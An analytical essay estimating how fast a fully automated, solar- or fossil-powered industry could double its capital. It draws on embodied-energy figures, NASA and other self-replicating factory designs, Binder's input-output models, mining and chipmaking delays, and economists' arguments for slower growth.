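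Even the longer doubling times in the table are too short. If construction takes two years, energy alone would permit a doubling every 81 days, but only if the industry had 500 factories under construction for every one in operation. The calculation includes the energy embodied in those unfinished factories, but not the cranes and robots needed to build them.

A single slow type of factory can hold back the rest. If the factories for silicon switches took 682 days to build and all the others took three weeks, the doubling time would rise from 16 days to about 60. At first, the industry could buy switches from existing chip factories instead of waiting for its own. But if it doubled every 16 days, its demand for switches would grow a thousandfold in 160 days, when a chip factory started on the first day would still be more than 500 days from opening.

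## Energy embodied in whole industrial systems, existing and proposed

Adding up factories and parts one at a time risks missing some. We can instead start with the mass of everything people have built and narrow it to the machinery a growing industry would have to copy.

### The mass of everything in use

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated that the human-made objects in use in 2020 weighed a little over 1.1 trillion tonnes (±6%). The estimate covers buildings, roads, machines and other solid objects, but not waste or the rock that miners move aside. It extends a yearly account that ends in 2015 by Krausmann and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the stock grew 23-fold over the 20th century. The stock was recently growing by 30 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate it would now be about 1.3 trillion tonnes.

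The table gives the 2020 stock by material and the delivered energy needed to make each material today. The figures for concrete and metals follow from those used earlier for power plants and smelters, and the others are rough values. The figures for asphalt and plastic include the energy in the oil they contain.

| Material | Mass (billion tonnes) | Energy (MJ/kg) | Total (exajoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
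| Concrete | 549 | 1 | 550 |
| Loose gravel and sand | 386 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Bricks | 92 | 3 | 280 |
| Asphalt | 65 | 2.5 | 160 |
| Metals | 39 | 30 | 1,170 |
| Wood, paper, glass and plastic | 23 | 20 | 460 |
| **Total** | **1,154** | **2.3** | **2,660** |

Metals make up 3% of the mass but 44% of the energy. The total leaves out the energy needed to shape the materials, haul them and build with them, and it counts electricity as delivered rather than as the primary energy used to generate it. A round figure of 4 MJ/kg of primary energy allows for all of this, probably generously. At 4 MJ/kg, 1.1 trillion tonnes embody about 4,400 exajoules, or roughly seven years of the world's energy supply.

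If people spent that entire supply on copying what they have already built, the stock would double in about five years, instead of the roughly 20 it has taken. Building 30 billion tonnes a year at 4 MJ/kg takes 120 exajoules, a fifth of the world's energy. Most of the rest heats buildings, moves vehicles, and makes consumables and replacements for worn-out goods.

### What a growing industry would have to copy

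Most of this mass serves people. Robots do not need houses, schools or shops, and an automated industry needs roads only to its own mines and plants. Counting only the metal cuts the embodied energy from 2,660 to 1,170 exajoules, and much of that metal is in building frames, cars and household goods.

Machinery is harder to separate because Elhacham and colleagues sort the stock by material rather than use. *Nested economies of scale in global city mass* (2025) estimates mass from building volumes and satellite maps of paved surfaces, so it doesn't include machines.

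Steel production gives a rough estimate of the mass of machinery in use. If a fifth of the 1,849 million tonnes of steel made each year goes into machines that last 20 years, those machines contain about 7.4 billion tonnes of steel. The true figure is lower because steelmakers produced less 20 years ago, but the machines also contain aluminum and copper. Eight billion tonnes is a reasonable upper estimate for the total, equal to a fifth of all metal in use and 0.7% of the stock of all materials in use. At 50 MJ/kg, the upper figure for machines made mostly of steel, this machinery embodies 400 exajoules, or about eight months of the world's energy supply.

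Machines also need foundations and roofs. If each tonne of machinery requires five tonnes of concrete and 0.3 tonnes of structural steel, the buildings add 14 MJ per kilogram of machinery, bringing the total to 64 MJ/kg.

### The energy-limited doubling time at today's figures

The growth equation for power plants and machines is *λ = 1/(τ + e/p)*, where τ is the payback time of the power plants and e/p is the time the machines take to use as much energy as they embody. The eight billion tonnes include turbines, generators and transformers, which τ already covers. The world's power plants have a capacity of around 10,000 gigawatts and, at 50 to 60 kg per kilowatt, contain 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes of machinery. The grid adds more. Subtracting one billion tonnes for both avoids counting this equipment twice.

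The remaining seven billion tonnes and their buildings embody about 450 exajoules. Industry uses roughly 170 exajoules of delivered energy a year, an average of 0.8 watts per kilogram of machinery. Dividing 450 by 170 gives an e/p of 2.6 years.

That is far longer than the 39 days calculated from Binder's figures for ten of today's industries. Binder's list includes many smelters and refineries, which use a lot of energy for the amount of equipment they have, and Binder assumes that they run at emergency levels. Much other machinery uses very little power for its weight. Even running at full power day and night, the press brake described earlier would take about 20 months to use as much energy as it embodies at 50 MJ/kg.

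For an automated industry, though, 2.6 years is probably too long. The seven billion tonnes include elevators, farm tractors and air conditioners that such an industry could mostly do without, and many factories stand idle at night. If robots kept the same mass of machinery running for longer and its average power use doubled, e/p would fall to 1.3 years.

The table combines these figures with payback times for solar plants that include the grid and batteries. The Kansas values come from the earlier estimates, and the same system would have a payback time of about 1.5 years in Phoenix.

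| Power supply | Machinery | τ (years) | e/p (years) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, Phoenix, lower battery figure | Binder's ten industries, emergency use | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Solar, Kansas, lower battery figure | World average, twice today's power use | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Solar, Kansas, upper battery figure | World average, today's power use | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Nuclear | World average, twice today's power use | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

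If energy were the only limit, automated industry using today's technology and solar power could double about every two years, with a plausible range of one to three and a half years. These figures leave out lead time. Robots would add only a few days to the doubling time.

The middle estimate could easily be off by half a year, mainly because nobody seems to have measured how much productive machinery the world has. Even so, better solar panels would shorten the doubling time less than the payback time suggests. If the panels, grid and batteries in the second row took half as much energy to build, the doubling time would fall from 2.1 years to 1.5, rather than halving to 1.1. Binder's estimate of about a year for the whole US economy is near the bottom of the range.

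### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers have also designed complete factories that would copy themselves, mostly for use on the Moon, and their power budgets provide a comparison. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982) describes the best-known design, which came from a 1980 NASA summer study. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 meters across. Robots would dig up lunar soil, chemical plants would separate it into elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts for a second factory. A roof of solar cells would supply the electricity.

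The seed draws 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tonnes of its own components in one "working year". If that means a full year of running time,

*energy per kilogram = 1.7 MW × 31.6 million seconds ÷ 100,000 kg = 540 MJ/kg*

This figure is more than ten times that for ordinary machinery. It includes the 22-tonne solar roof, so a growth calculation should not add a separate payback time for the power plant. It excludes the sunlight that the factory focuses directly on soil and metal to melt them.

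The study's power estimate ranges from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, or about 150 to 3,600 MJ/kg. Nearly all of the spread comes from the chemical plants, which use about 80% of the power in the low case and 96% in the high one. They have to extract every element from ordinary soil, whereas industry on Earth starts from ores in which the metal is already concentrated.

How much soil they need depends on how many elements the factory contains. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate the soil needed per kilogram of product for three lists of elements:

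| List of elements | Number of elements | Soil for complete self-supply (kg per kg of product) |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory design | 18 | 45 |
| Average materials that people consume, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 |
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 |

For all three lists, 2 to 14 kg of soil would supply more than 90% of the product's mass. The rest of the digging would be for the rare elements in the last few percent. If handling a kilogram of soil took about 0.05 MJ, as grinding a kilogram of copper ore does on Earth, the lunar design would need 2.4 MJ per kilogram of product and the US list about 160 MJ. An industry that had to get its materials from ordinary rock would save a lot of energy by designing its machines to use mostly common elements.

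The study's text projects that output will reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years, but its table gives these as working years, equal to 20 calendar years, presumably because the Sun is below the horizon for half of each lunar month. The million tonnes also assumes that all existing factories work together on each new one, so that it starts work sooner. The number of factories then grows 2.7-fold per working year, as in the payback equation with full reinvestment, and doubles about every 17 calendar months. If each factory builds its own copy alone, the number doubles every two calendar years, and output after 20 years is only about 51,000 tonnes a year.

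### A smaller start with parts from Earth

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose landing much less equipment and letting the industry become more capable over six generations. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes, draws 64 kilowatts and makes 4 kg of parts an hour. It therefore uses 58 MJ of electricity per kg of parts, close to the figure for machines made mostly of steel. Running continuously, the set would take 80 days to make its own weight in parts.

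The agreement with measured figures is partly luck, because it depends on the assumed printing speed. Eight 3D printers use 40 of the 64 kilowatts, and the model assumes that each prints 0.5 kg an hour. Metzger and colleagues give a rate of only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour for commercial printers. At 0.1 kg an hour and the same power, printing would take 180 MJ/kg instead of 36, and the total would rise to about 200 MJ/kg. Metzger and colleagues expect faster printers, and suggest that printing molds and casting most of the parts would be faster still.

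The metal refinery's energy use looks low, at 10 kilowatts to make 3.15 kg an hour, or 11 MJ/kg. That is above the thermodynamic minimum for iron, 6.6 MJ/kg, but well below the minimum for aluminum, 29 MJ/kg. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight would supply extra heat. The 58 MJ/kg figure leaves this heat out, but a full energy budget would have to include it.

The second generation of machines, made of crude alloys, would also weigh two and a half times as much as the originals, so making them would take 200 days of operation. With sunlight available 70% of the time, that is about nine and a half months.

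### A factory with human guidance

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a factory that people would operate on site or remotely from Earth. The factory would make most of its own parts and import the most complicated machinery. Shubov gives no energy budget or doubling time, but says that a factory that doubled in under a year could become a large colony within two decades.

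The paper's later stages imply that a colony with about a trillion tonnes of structures and machinery would have 5 to 10 million gigawatts of electricity, or 5 to 10 watts per kilogram. If the colony took a year to copy itself and the new machines started work only at the end, 160 to 320 MJ would be available for each kilogram built. This figure does not show how much energy the construction would require.

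Shubov also estimates how long machines take to process their own weight in product. A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe needs two days, and machines that make nuts need 10 to 26 days. Since most parts pass through about five machines, the total comes to 12 to 20 days. Supplying 50 MJ/kg at 5 to 10 watts per kilogram would take 58 to 116 days, so the power supply would probably limit this factory more than the machines that shape its parts.

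### How the designs compare

The first row of this table leaves out power plants, while the other rows include them.

| System | Average power (watts per kg) | Time to use its embodied energy | Energy (MJ/kg) | Source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's machinery and its buildings | 0.8 | 2.6 years | 64 | Existing chip factories |
| NASA lunar factory | 17 | 1 year of running | 540 (150–3,600) | Own plant, no power figure |
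| Metzger and colleagues, first set | 8 | 80 days of running | 58, or 200 with slow printers | Earth |
| Shubov, later stages | 5–10 | 1 year (assumed) | 160–320 | Earth at first |

The proposed systems would copy themselves faster than today's industry mainly because they would use more power per kilogram of equipment. NASA's factory would take about eight times as much energy per kilogram to build as today's machinery, but it would draw more than 20 times as much power per kilogram.

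None of them is good evidence that ordinary machinery needs hundreds of megajoules per kilogram. Nobody has built such a factory, and Freitas and Gilbreath call their own numbers "only crude estimates". For an industry on Earth with access to ores, measurements from real smelters and factories deserve much more weight.

### The missing chip factories

All three designs avoid most of the problem of making electronics. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same lunar factory, report that earlier studies expected manufacturing in space to supply 90 to 96% of its own needs. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. NASA's table lists an electronics plant only in brackets, at 3 tonnes and with no power figure. A large modern chip factory can hold 2,000 machines, which would have to average 1.5 kg each to fit within 3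 tonnes.

Including the energy embodied in the electronics would raise the totals only moderately. Electronics make up about 5% of the mass of the first set in the model by Metzger and colleagues. At 450 MJ/kg, the figure for an AI processor card with its heat sink, they would add 23 MJ/kg to the total of 58. At the same figure, the NASA seed's 2.2-tonne central computer would add about 10 MJ/kg to the total of 540. It would add about 180 MJ/kg if it consisted entirely of packaged memory chips.

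The larger omission is the equipment that makes the chips. If each of the 2,000 machines weighed only 2 tonnes, a chip factory would weigh 40 times as much as the whole NASA seed. The seed would have to double nine times before one such factory made up less than a tenth of the industry's mass. Metzger and colleagues therefore postpone chipmaking until the fifth generation. The third generation has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the weight of the first set, so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories. They do not think the industry could import chips forever, because the mass needed from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry.

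## Whether energy or something else sets the doubling time

If energy were the only limit, automated industry using solar power and today's technology could double about every two years. Models that cover every industry can test whether other shortages would slow this growth, because they also include the buildings, vehicles and machines an industry needs before it can produce anything.

### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

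*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of essays, uses a calculation from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest growth an economy could sustain if it reinvested all its output.

The invented metal and machinery economy used earlier to illustrate input-output tables can show how this works. Making a dollar of metal takes $0.20 of metal and $0.10 of machinery parts, and making a dollar of machinery takes $0.30 of metal and $0.10 of parts. Suppose metal producers also need $1 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, machinery makers need $0.50, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

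To make $100 of machinery a year, this economy must also make $37.50 of metal. The two industries use $13.75 of the machinery as parts, which leaves $86.25 for new machines. They have $87.50 of machines at work, so a year's new machines equal 99% of the stock. Ten percentage points of that replace worn-out machines. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.89 per year and doubles in a little over nine months.

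Binder solves the same balance for 398 US industries, using 2017 input-output tables and government data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Robots and computing replace the workers, at a cost that depends on each industry's wage bill. In the mix of industries that grows fastest, machinery would have 16 times its present share of output, and primary metals 11 times.

| Case | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
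|---|---|---|
| Free labor, today's operating hours | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Robots and computing, today's operating hours | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing, plants running day and night | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Day and night, nuclear power at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Day and night, solar with four-hour batteries at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |
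| Day and night, solar with four-hour batteries at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 |

The central result, 0.79 per year, assumes today's mix of fuels. Coarser tables for other rich countries, with free labor and today's operating hours, give rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder considers unreliable.

In the table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. This doesn't support Binder's statement elsewhere that even such a rise would not affect growth significantly. The solar figures are somewhat optimistic because four hours of storage would not carry industry through the night, as Binder agreed when a reader pointed this out.

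### Faster growth with methods that already exist

Part 3 of the series keeps to known technology but lets the robots choose how to use it. Removing offices, payroll departments, driver's cabs and other things that exist only for human workers raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, with short construction delays included. Binder then considers three less certain changes:

- Average plants could move closer to the best ones. A plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap.
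- Owners could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, as in Binder's solar design.
- Industries could use more labor and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace.

Together, these bring the rate to about 1.3 per year. Binder also lets the model use production methods from US tables for 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987. Over seventy years, American industry has replaced workers with equipment, so its output now takes more capital, and the fastest growth its methods allow has more than halved. If robots are cheap, a steel mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery may be the better choice. The highest result is 1.84 per year, and Binder's central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

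The upper half of that range is poorly supported. The limits on how light equipment could become are Claude's estimates and aren't based on measurements. A 1947 table lists what a steel mill bought, but not how its workers ran it.

These rates also depend on fossil fuels. Part 1 estimates that duplicating the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels of oil that remain. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and there is far more coal, though burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. So a fossil-fueled economy could grow at these rates for only a few doublings before it had to change its energy supply.

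### When energy is the tightest limit

Part 4 compares industries by payback time, which is how long an industry's equipment takes to make enough of the industry's product to replace that equipment, counting everything its suppliers use. The calculation assumes that plants run day and night and that nobody builds anything for human workers.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy supply | Payback with solar electricity |
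|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Lifting and conveying equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

With solar power, electricity has a payback time about 20 times as long as any other industry listed, so energy is clearly the tightest limit. With fossil fuels, the energy industries still have the longest payback times, but only by a small margin. When Binder makes energy free in the fossil-fueled model, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

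A simple rule reproduces these results fairly well. A rate of 1.5 per year with free energy means that everything else has a combined payback time of 0.67 years. Adding the energy payback time τ gives

*λ ≈ 1/(τ + 0.67)*

For today's oil, gas and electricity, τ is 0.19 years and the rule gives 1.16, almost exactly Binder's result. For solar electricity, the rule gives 0.45, slightly below Binder's 0.48. The rule is the earlier equation for power plants and machines, with 0.67 years in place of e/p. The 0.67 years lies between the 0.1 years for Binder's ten energy-intensive industries and the 1.3 to 2.6 years estimated from the mass of the world's machinery.

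The next table applies the rule to several energy supplies. The last column assumes that everything the economy builds waits half a year, on average, before it starts work.

| Energy supply | Energy payback (years) | Doubling time, no delay (months) | Doubling time, half-year delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas solar plant with grid and batteries, upper figure | 2.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Solar electricity in Binder's tables | 1.6 | 19 | 22 |
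| Today's fossil fuels and electricity | 0.2 | 7 | 11 |
| Binder's lightweight solar design | 0.03 | 6 | 9 |
| Free energy | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Energy makes up more than half of the total when its payback time exceeds eight months. This is the case for every solar plant with a grid connection and batteries considered so far, except Binder's design. With a payback time of ten days, even unlimited energy would shorten the doubling time by only about a week. Binder's lightweight solar power could double about every two weeks if the factories in its supply chain were equally light. If other industries stayed as they are, it would allow a doubling about every six months.

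Machine tools account for less than a month of the remaining 0.67 years, and the rest comes from construction, vehicles, metals and hundreds of smaller industries. Halving the equipment needed for any one of these industries would barely change the growth rate.

A short energy payback time doesn't guarantee fast growth. Nuclear plants repay their embodied energy in about six weeks, but switching to them from fossil fuels cuts growth in Part 1 from 0.79 to 0.50 per year, about the same as switching to solar with batteries. Reactors presumably need much more precision equipment and construction work than their embodied energy suggests.

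### Two cruder estimates of about a year

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure in two other ways. They first compared what US factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note says billions, apparently by mistake). At that rate, manufacturers would need about two years to add as much value as their physical capital is worth.

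About half of that value pays for human labor, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the cost of replacing it. They also think AI management could speed things up by a factor of two to four, so they settle on a year or less. The two-year figure is a payback time, which would allow a doubling in about 17 months. However, the comparison leaves out mines and power plants, which tend to need more capital per unit of output than factories.

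The other estimate starts from wages. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night at twice the usual pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes robot makers use existing factories. If they normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling every year would make the factory part of a robot's cost ten times as large. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They give this method less weight.

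The estimates of about a year are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first approach, and all these estimates rely on prices from economies where people do the work. The energy calculation uses different data, and for solar power it gives a longer doubling time.

### Construction time

At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, construction delays lengthen the doubling time but aren't the main thing that sets it. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Part 1 finds that an average delay of half a year for buildings lowers growth to 0.68 per year, one year lowers it to 0.60, and two years lowers it to 0.49. Most factories take one to two years to build, which would put the doubling time at 12 to 14 months instead of 10 or 11.

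Binder expects robot crews to finish construction in three to six months and says Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days, though Tesla reported ten months. At this growth rate, the difference adds only a few weeks to each doubling. If other improvements brought the doubling time down to weeks, the main limit would be the roughly two years it takes to build smelters and chip factories.

The first doubling takes longest because today's economy produces the wrong mix of goods for rapid growth. Part 2 of Binder's series holds consumption at its present level and calculates how quickly the rest of the economy could shift toward growth. Machinery and metals double within months, since the US makes little of them compared with what such growth would require. Electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years, even if there are no construction delays and plants run day and night. Power generation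 is already a large industry, so planners would have little spare capacity to redirect, and new power plants need a lot of equipment.

With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. Scrapping offices and shops for parts would save a few months at most. Even these figures assume that robots can do all the work from the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a gradual beginning, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

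Energy production is therefore the slowest part of the transition, even though today's power plants soon generate as much energy as it took to build them. It is the slowest because so much equipment has to be in place before output can double.

### Mines

Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.8 years to go from discovery to production, nearly three times as long as those that opened in the 1990s (Manalo, *From 6 years to 18 years*, 2025). S&P Global (2026) gives an average of 14 years for 203 working mines and nearly 30 years for 29 still being planned, and blames slow permits. According to S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024), American mines take 29 years on average, longer than mines in any other country except Zambia.

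One critic of the Forethought note argued that such delays make a yearly doubling impossible. The critic put exploration and feasibility studies at more than ten years, planning and permits at 1.8 years, and construction and starting production at 2.6 years.

One of the note's authors replied that a three-year wait for a new mine does not limit industry to doubling every three years, because it can build several mines at once. An industry that doubles every year needs eight times as many mines after three years, so it must have seven under construction for each one in operation. That seems feasible, since mining is only about 1% of US output by Binder's count.

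The reply works for construction time but not for the whole time from discovery to production. If every mine took 16 years from discovery, an industry that doubled annually would need more than 65,000 mines in preparation for each working one. Even at six years, the shortest time among 127 mines that S&P Global examined, it would need 63. The industry would have to start with deposits that geologists have already found, and governments would have to issue permits much faster.

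An automated industry that started small could rely on existing mines for some time. Even if it doubled every year, an industry that started at a million tonnes of steel would not need the world's entire 2025 steel output until its twelfth year. A country that tried to convert its whole economy at once would have far less time before it outgrew existing supplies.

Poorer ore is a separate problem. Part 1 estimates how much more equipment mines would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew:

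| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Lithium | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium, used in strong magnets | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Binder finds that the extra equipment for metal mining would lower growth by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings. Most of the metal a fast-growing economy needs is steel, and iron ore is plentiful.

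Copper could become a harder limit soon afterward. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can collect. Its atoms are instead held within ordinary minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Tenfold growth takes a little over three doublings, so an industry that doubled every year could reach it in under four years.

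By then, automated industry would need to have replaced most of its copper with aluminum. An aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire with the same resistance but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminum. Motors and transformers wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times as large. Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace because ferrite, the common alternative, stores roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy.

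### Chip factories and their equipment

One reader of Part 1 expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that the economy can compensate for long construction times by expanding chipmaking earlier. The reader doubted that spending more could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the limit around the fourth doubling instead of the first.

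The input-output tables can't settle whether energy or something else sets the doubling time. Computing has the shortest payback time in Binder's comparison, at ten days, but the tables describe an industry that already has its suppliers and trained staff. Binder also concedes that a shortage might not show up because the tables group chips with other products.

Construction records suggest that a yearly doubling would be hard but conceivable. New chip factories have taken an average of 682 days to build. At that pace, an industry that doubled every year would need between two and three factories under construction for each one in operation, and one that doubled every six months would need 12. The makers of lithography scanners and other specialized tools would have to expand even earlier, as would their suppliers of mirrors and lasers.

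Better chips would ease the shortage. Forethought states that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If chip output also doubled every two years, total computing power would double every year. A reader objected that the underlying data show computing power per dollar doubling every four to five years, and a co-author accepted the correction. At that slower rate, total computing power would double about every 16 or 17 months, still faster than the solar-powered economy in Binder's tables.

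Much of a robot's electronics could also come from older and simpler production lines. The shortage would be worst if each robot needed far more computing than the estimate for the human brain that Binder uses, or if every motor drive needed the newest kind of chip.

In Part 4, Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that vehicles, robots and chips might, because they have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. A physical minimum is much harder to work out for these than for a solar panel. Davidson and Hadshar's faster later doublings assume that robots get cheaper with experience, and they similarly warn that any type of equipment whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

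### Know-how

A design and a list of materials are often not enough to run a factory. Another reader of the Forethought note gave the example of a machine that works only if the operator tightens a particular screw first. Workers learn many such things on the job and never write them down, so an AI system would have to learn them before it could take over their work.

Differences between factories suggest that this knowledge is valuable and spreads slowly. The gap between average and top plants described in Part 3 exists within single industries in one country, even though managers there can hire each other's staff and buy the same machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

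The same figures are also a reason to expect AI to help. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI systems watch and advise them. The recordings would capture many of the unwritten tricks, and once one system had learned them, its owners could copy it to every plant. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers, better organization and a shift of office staff into manual work could together raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. This estimate is a guess built from several rough factors, and it assumes that existing equipment and material supplies could handle ten times as much work.

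Know-how is hardest to obtain when very few firms have it. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet scanners, which its engineers and suppliers spent decades developing. Without ASML's cooperation, an automated industry would have to repeat much of that work or use older chips.

This limit should weaken over time, while the energy needed to separate iron from oxygen stays the same. The limit matters most in the first few years, and again whenever the industry adopts something nobody has made in quantity, such as Binder's perovskite film. It also applies to Part 3's older production methods, since few people alive have run a steel mill the way Americans did in 1947.

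### Consumption and permits

The fastest growth rates all assume full reinvestment. If people still consumed four-fifths of output, as they do now, an industry that could double every two years would take ten years to double, and longer once it had to replace worn-out machines. Reinvesting a larger share of output would speed up growth more than any improvement in solar panels or construction.

Economists usually expect people to save more when saving pays better. In the standard model that Part 1 uses, growth is

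*g = (λ − ρ)/η*

where λ is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. If ρ is small and η is 2, people reinvest half of output and the economy grows at half its maximum rate. With construction delays and higher costs for mining and energy, Binder's maximum is 0.59 per year, and consumption lowers it to 0.32, a doubling every 2.2 years.

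Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outproduce one that reinvested half. In Part 2, however, reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make machinery can't absorb any more.

Permits also reduce the reinvested share, because if governments approve only a few power plants and mines each year, owners have to spend the rest of their output on something else. Binder argues that such limits would not last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the countries that allowed it would become far richer. That may well be right over decades, but the long waits for American mines show that governments can restrict a profitable industry for many years, even when they want the minerals.

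### The case for much slower growth

Many economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, and their main reason has little to do with energy or mines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. They call the scarcest ones "weak links", because output cannot grow far beyond what those tasks allow. In a simple case with two tasks, output might be

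*Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)*

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that workers or machines carry out. If both equal 1, output is 0.5. Unlimited machines for the first task would raise output only to 1. Binder's test with free energy shows a similar effect, because removing one cost leaves all the others in place.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In their projections, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that hold back output. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti got the history of which tasks businesses automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call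 "heroic".

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to such bottlenecks. Binder's calculation leaves them out because it starts from the point where machines can do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction. Jones and Tonetti mostly ask how long it will take to reach that point. Both could be right if full automation is decades away and very fast growth follows it.

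Binder also argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of labor. The argument is good for tasks that most people could learn quickly, but much weaker if the remaining task is maintaining chipmaking equipment, which takes years to learn.

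The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes forecasts that rely on a model in which output rises in proportion to capital. Binder's calculation is a detailed version of that model, since it assumes that twice as many mines, mills and factories make twice as much. The tables for poorer ore are a partial answer to this criticism, but they don't cover suitable land, cooling water or room on the roads. The essay still predicts that AI will transform the world, but at growth rates far below those in the explosive forecasts.

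Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the point about land and natural resources, and adds that slow change in organizations and politics could hold back everything else. It also notes that software is only about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would not greatly raise output. This is a strong reason not to expect a boom from AI that works only on computers, but it does not apply to robots that can build power plants.

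Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, commented that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Similarly, the energy limit can rule out a solar-powered economy that doubles every month with today's panels, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build one that doubles every two years.
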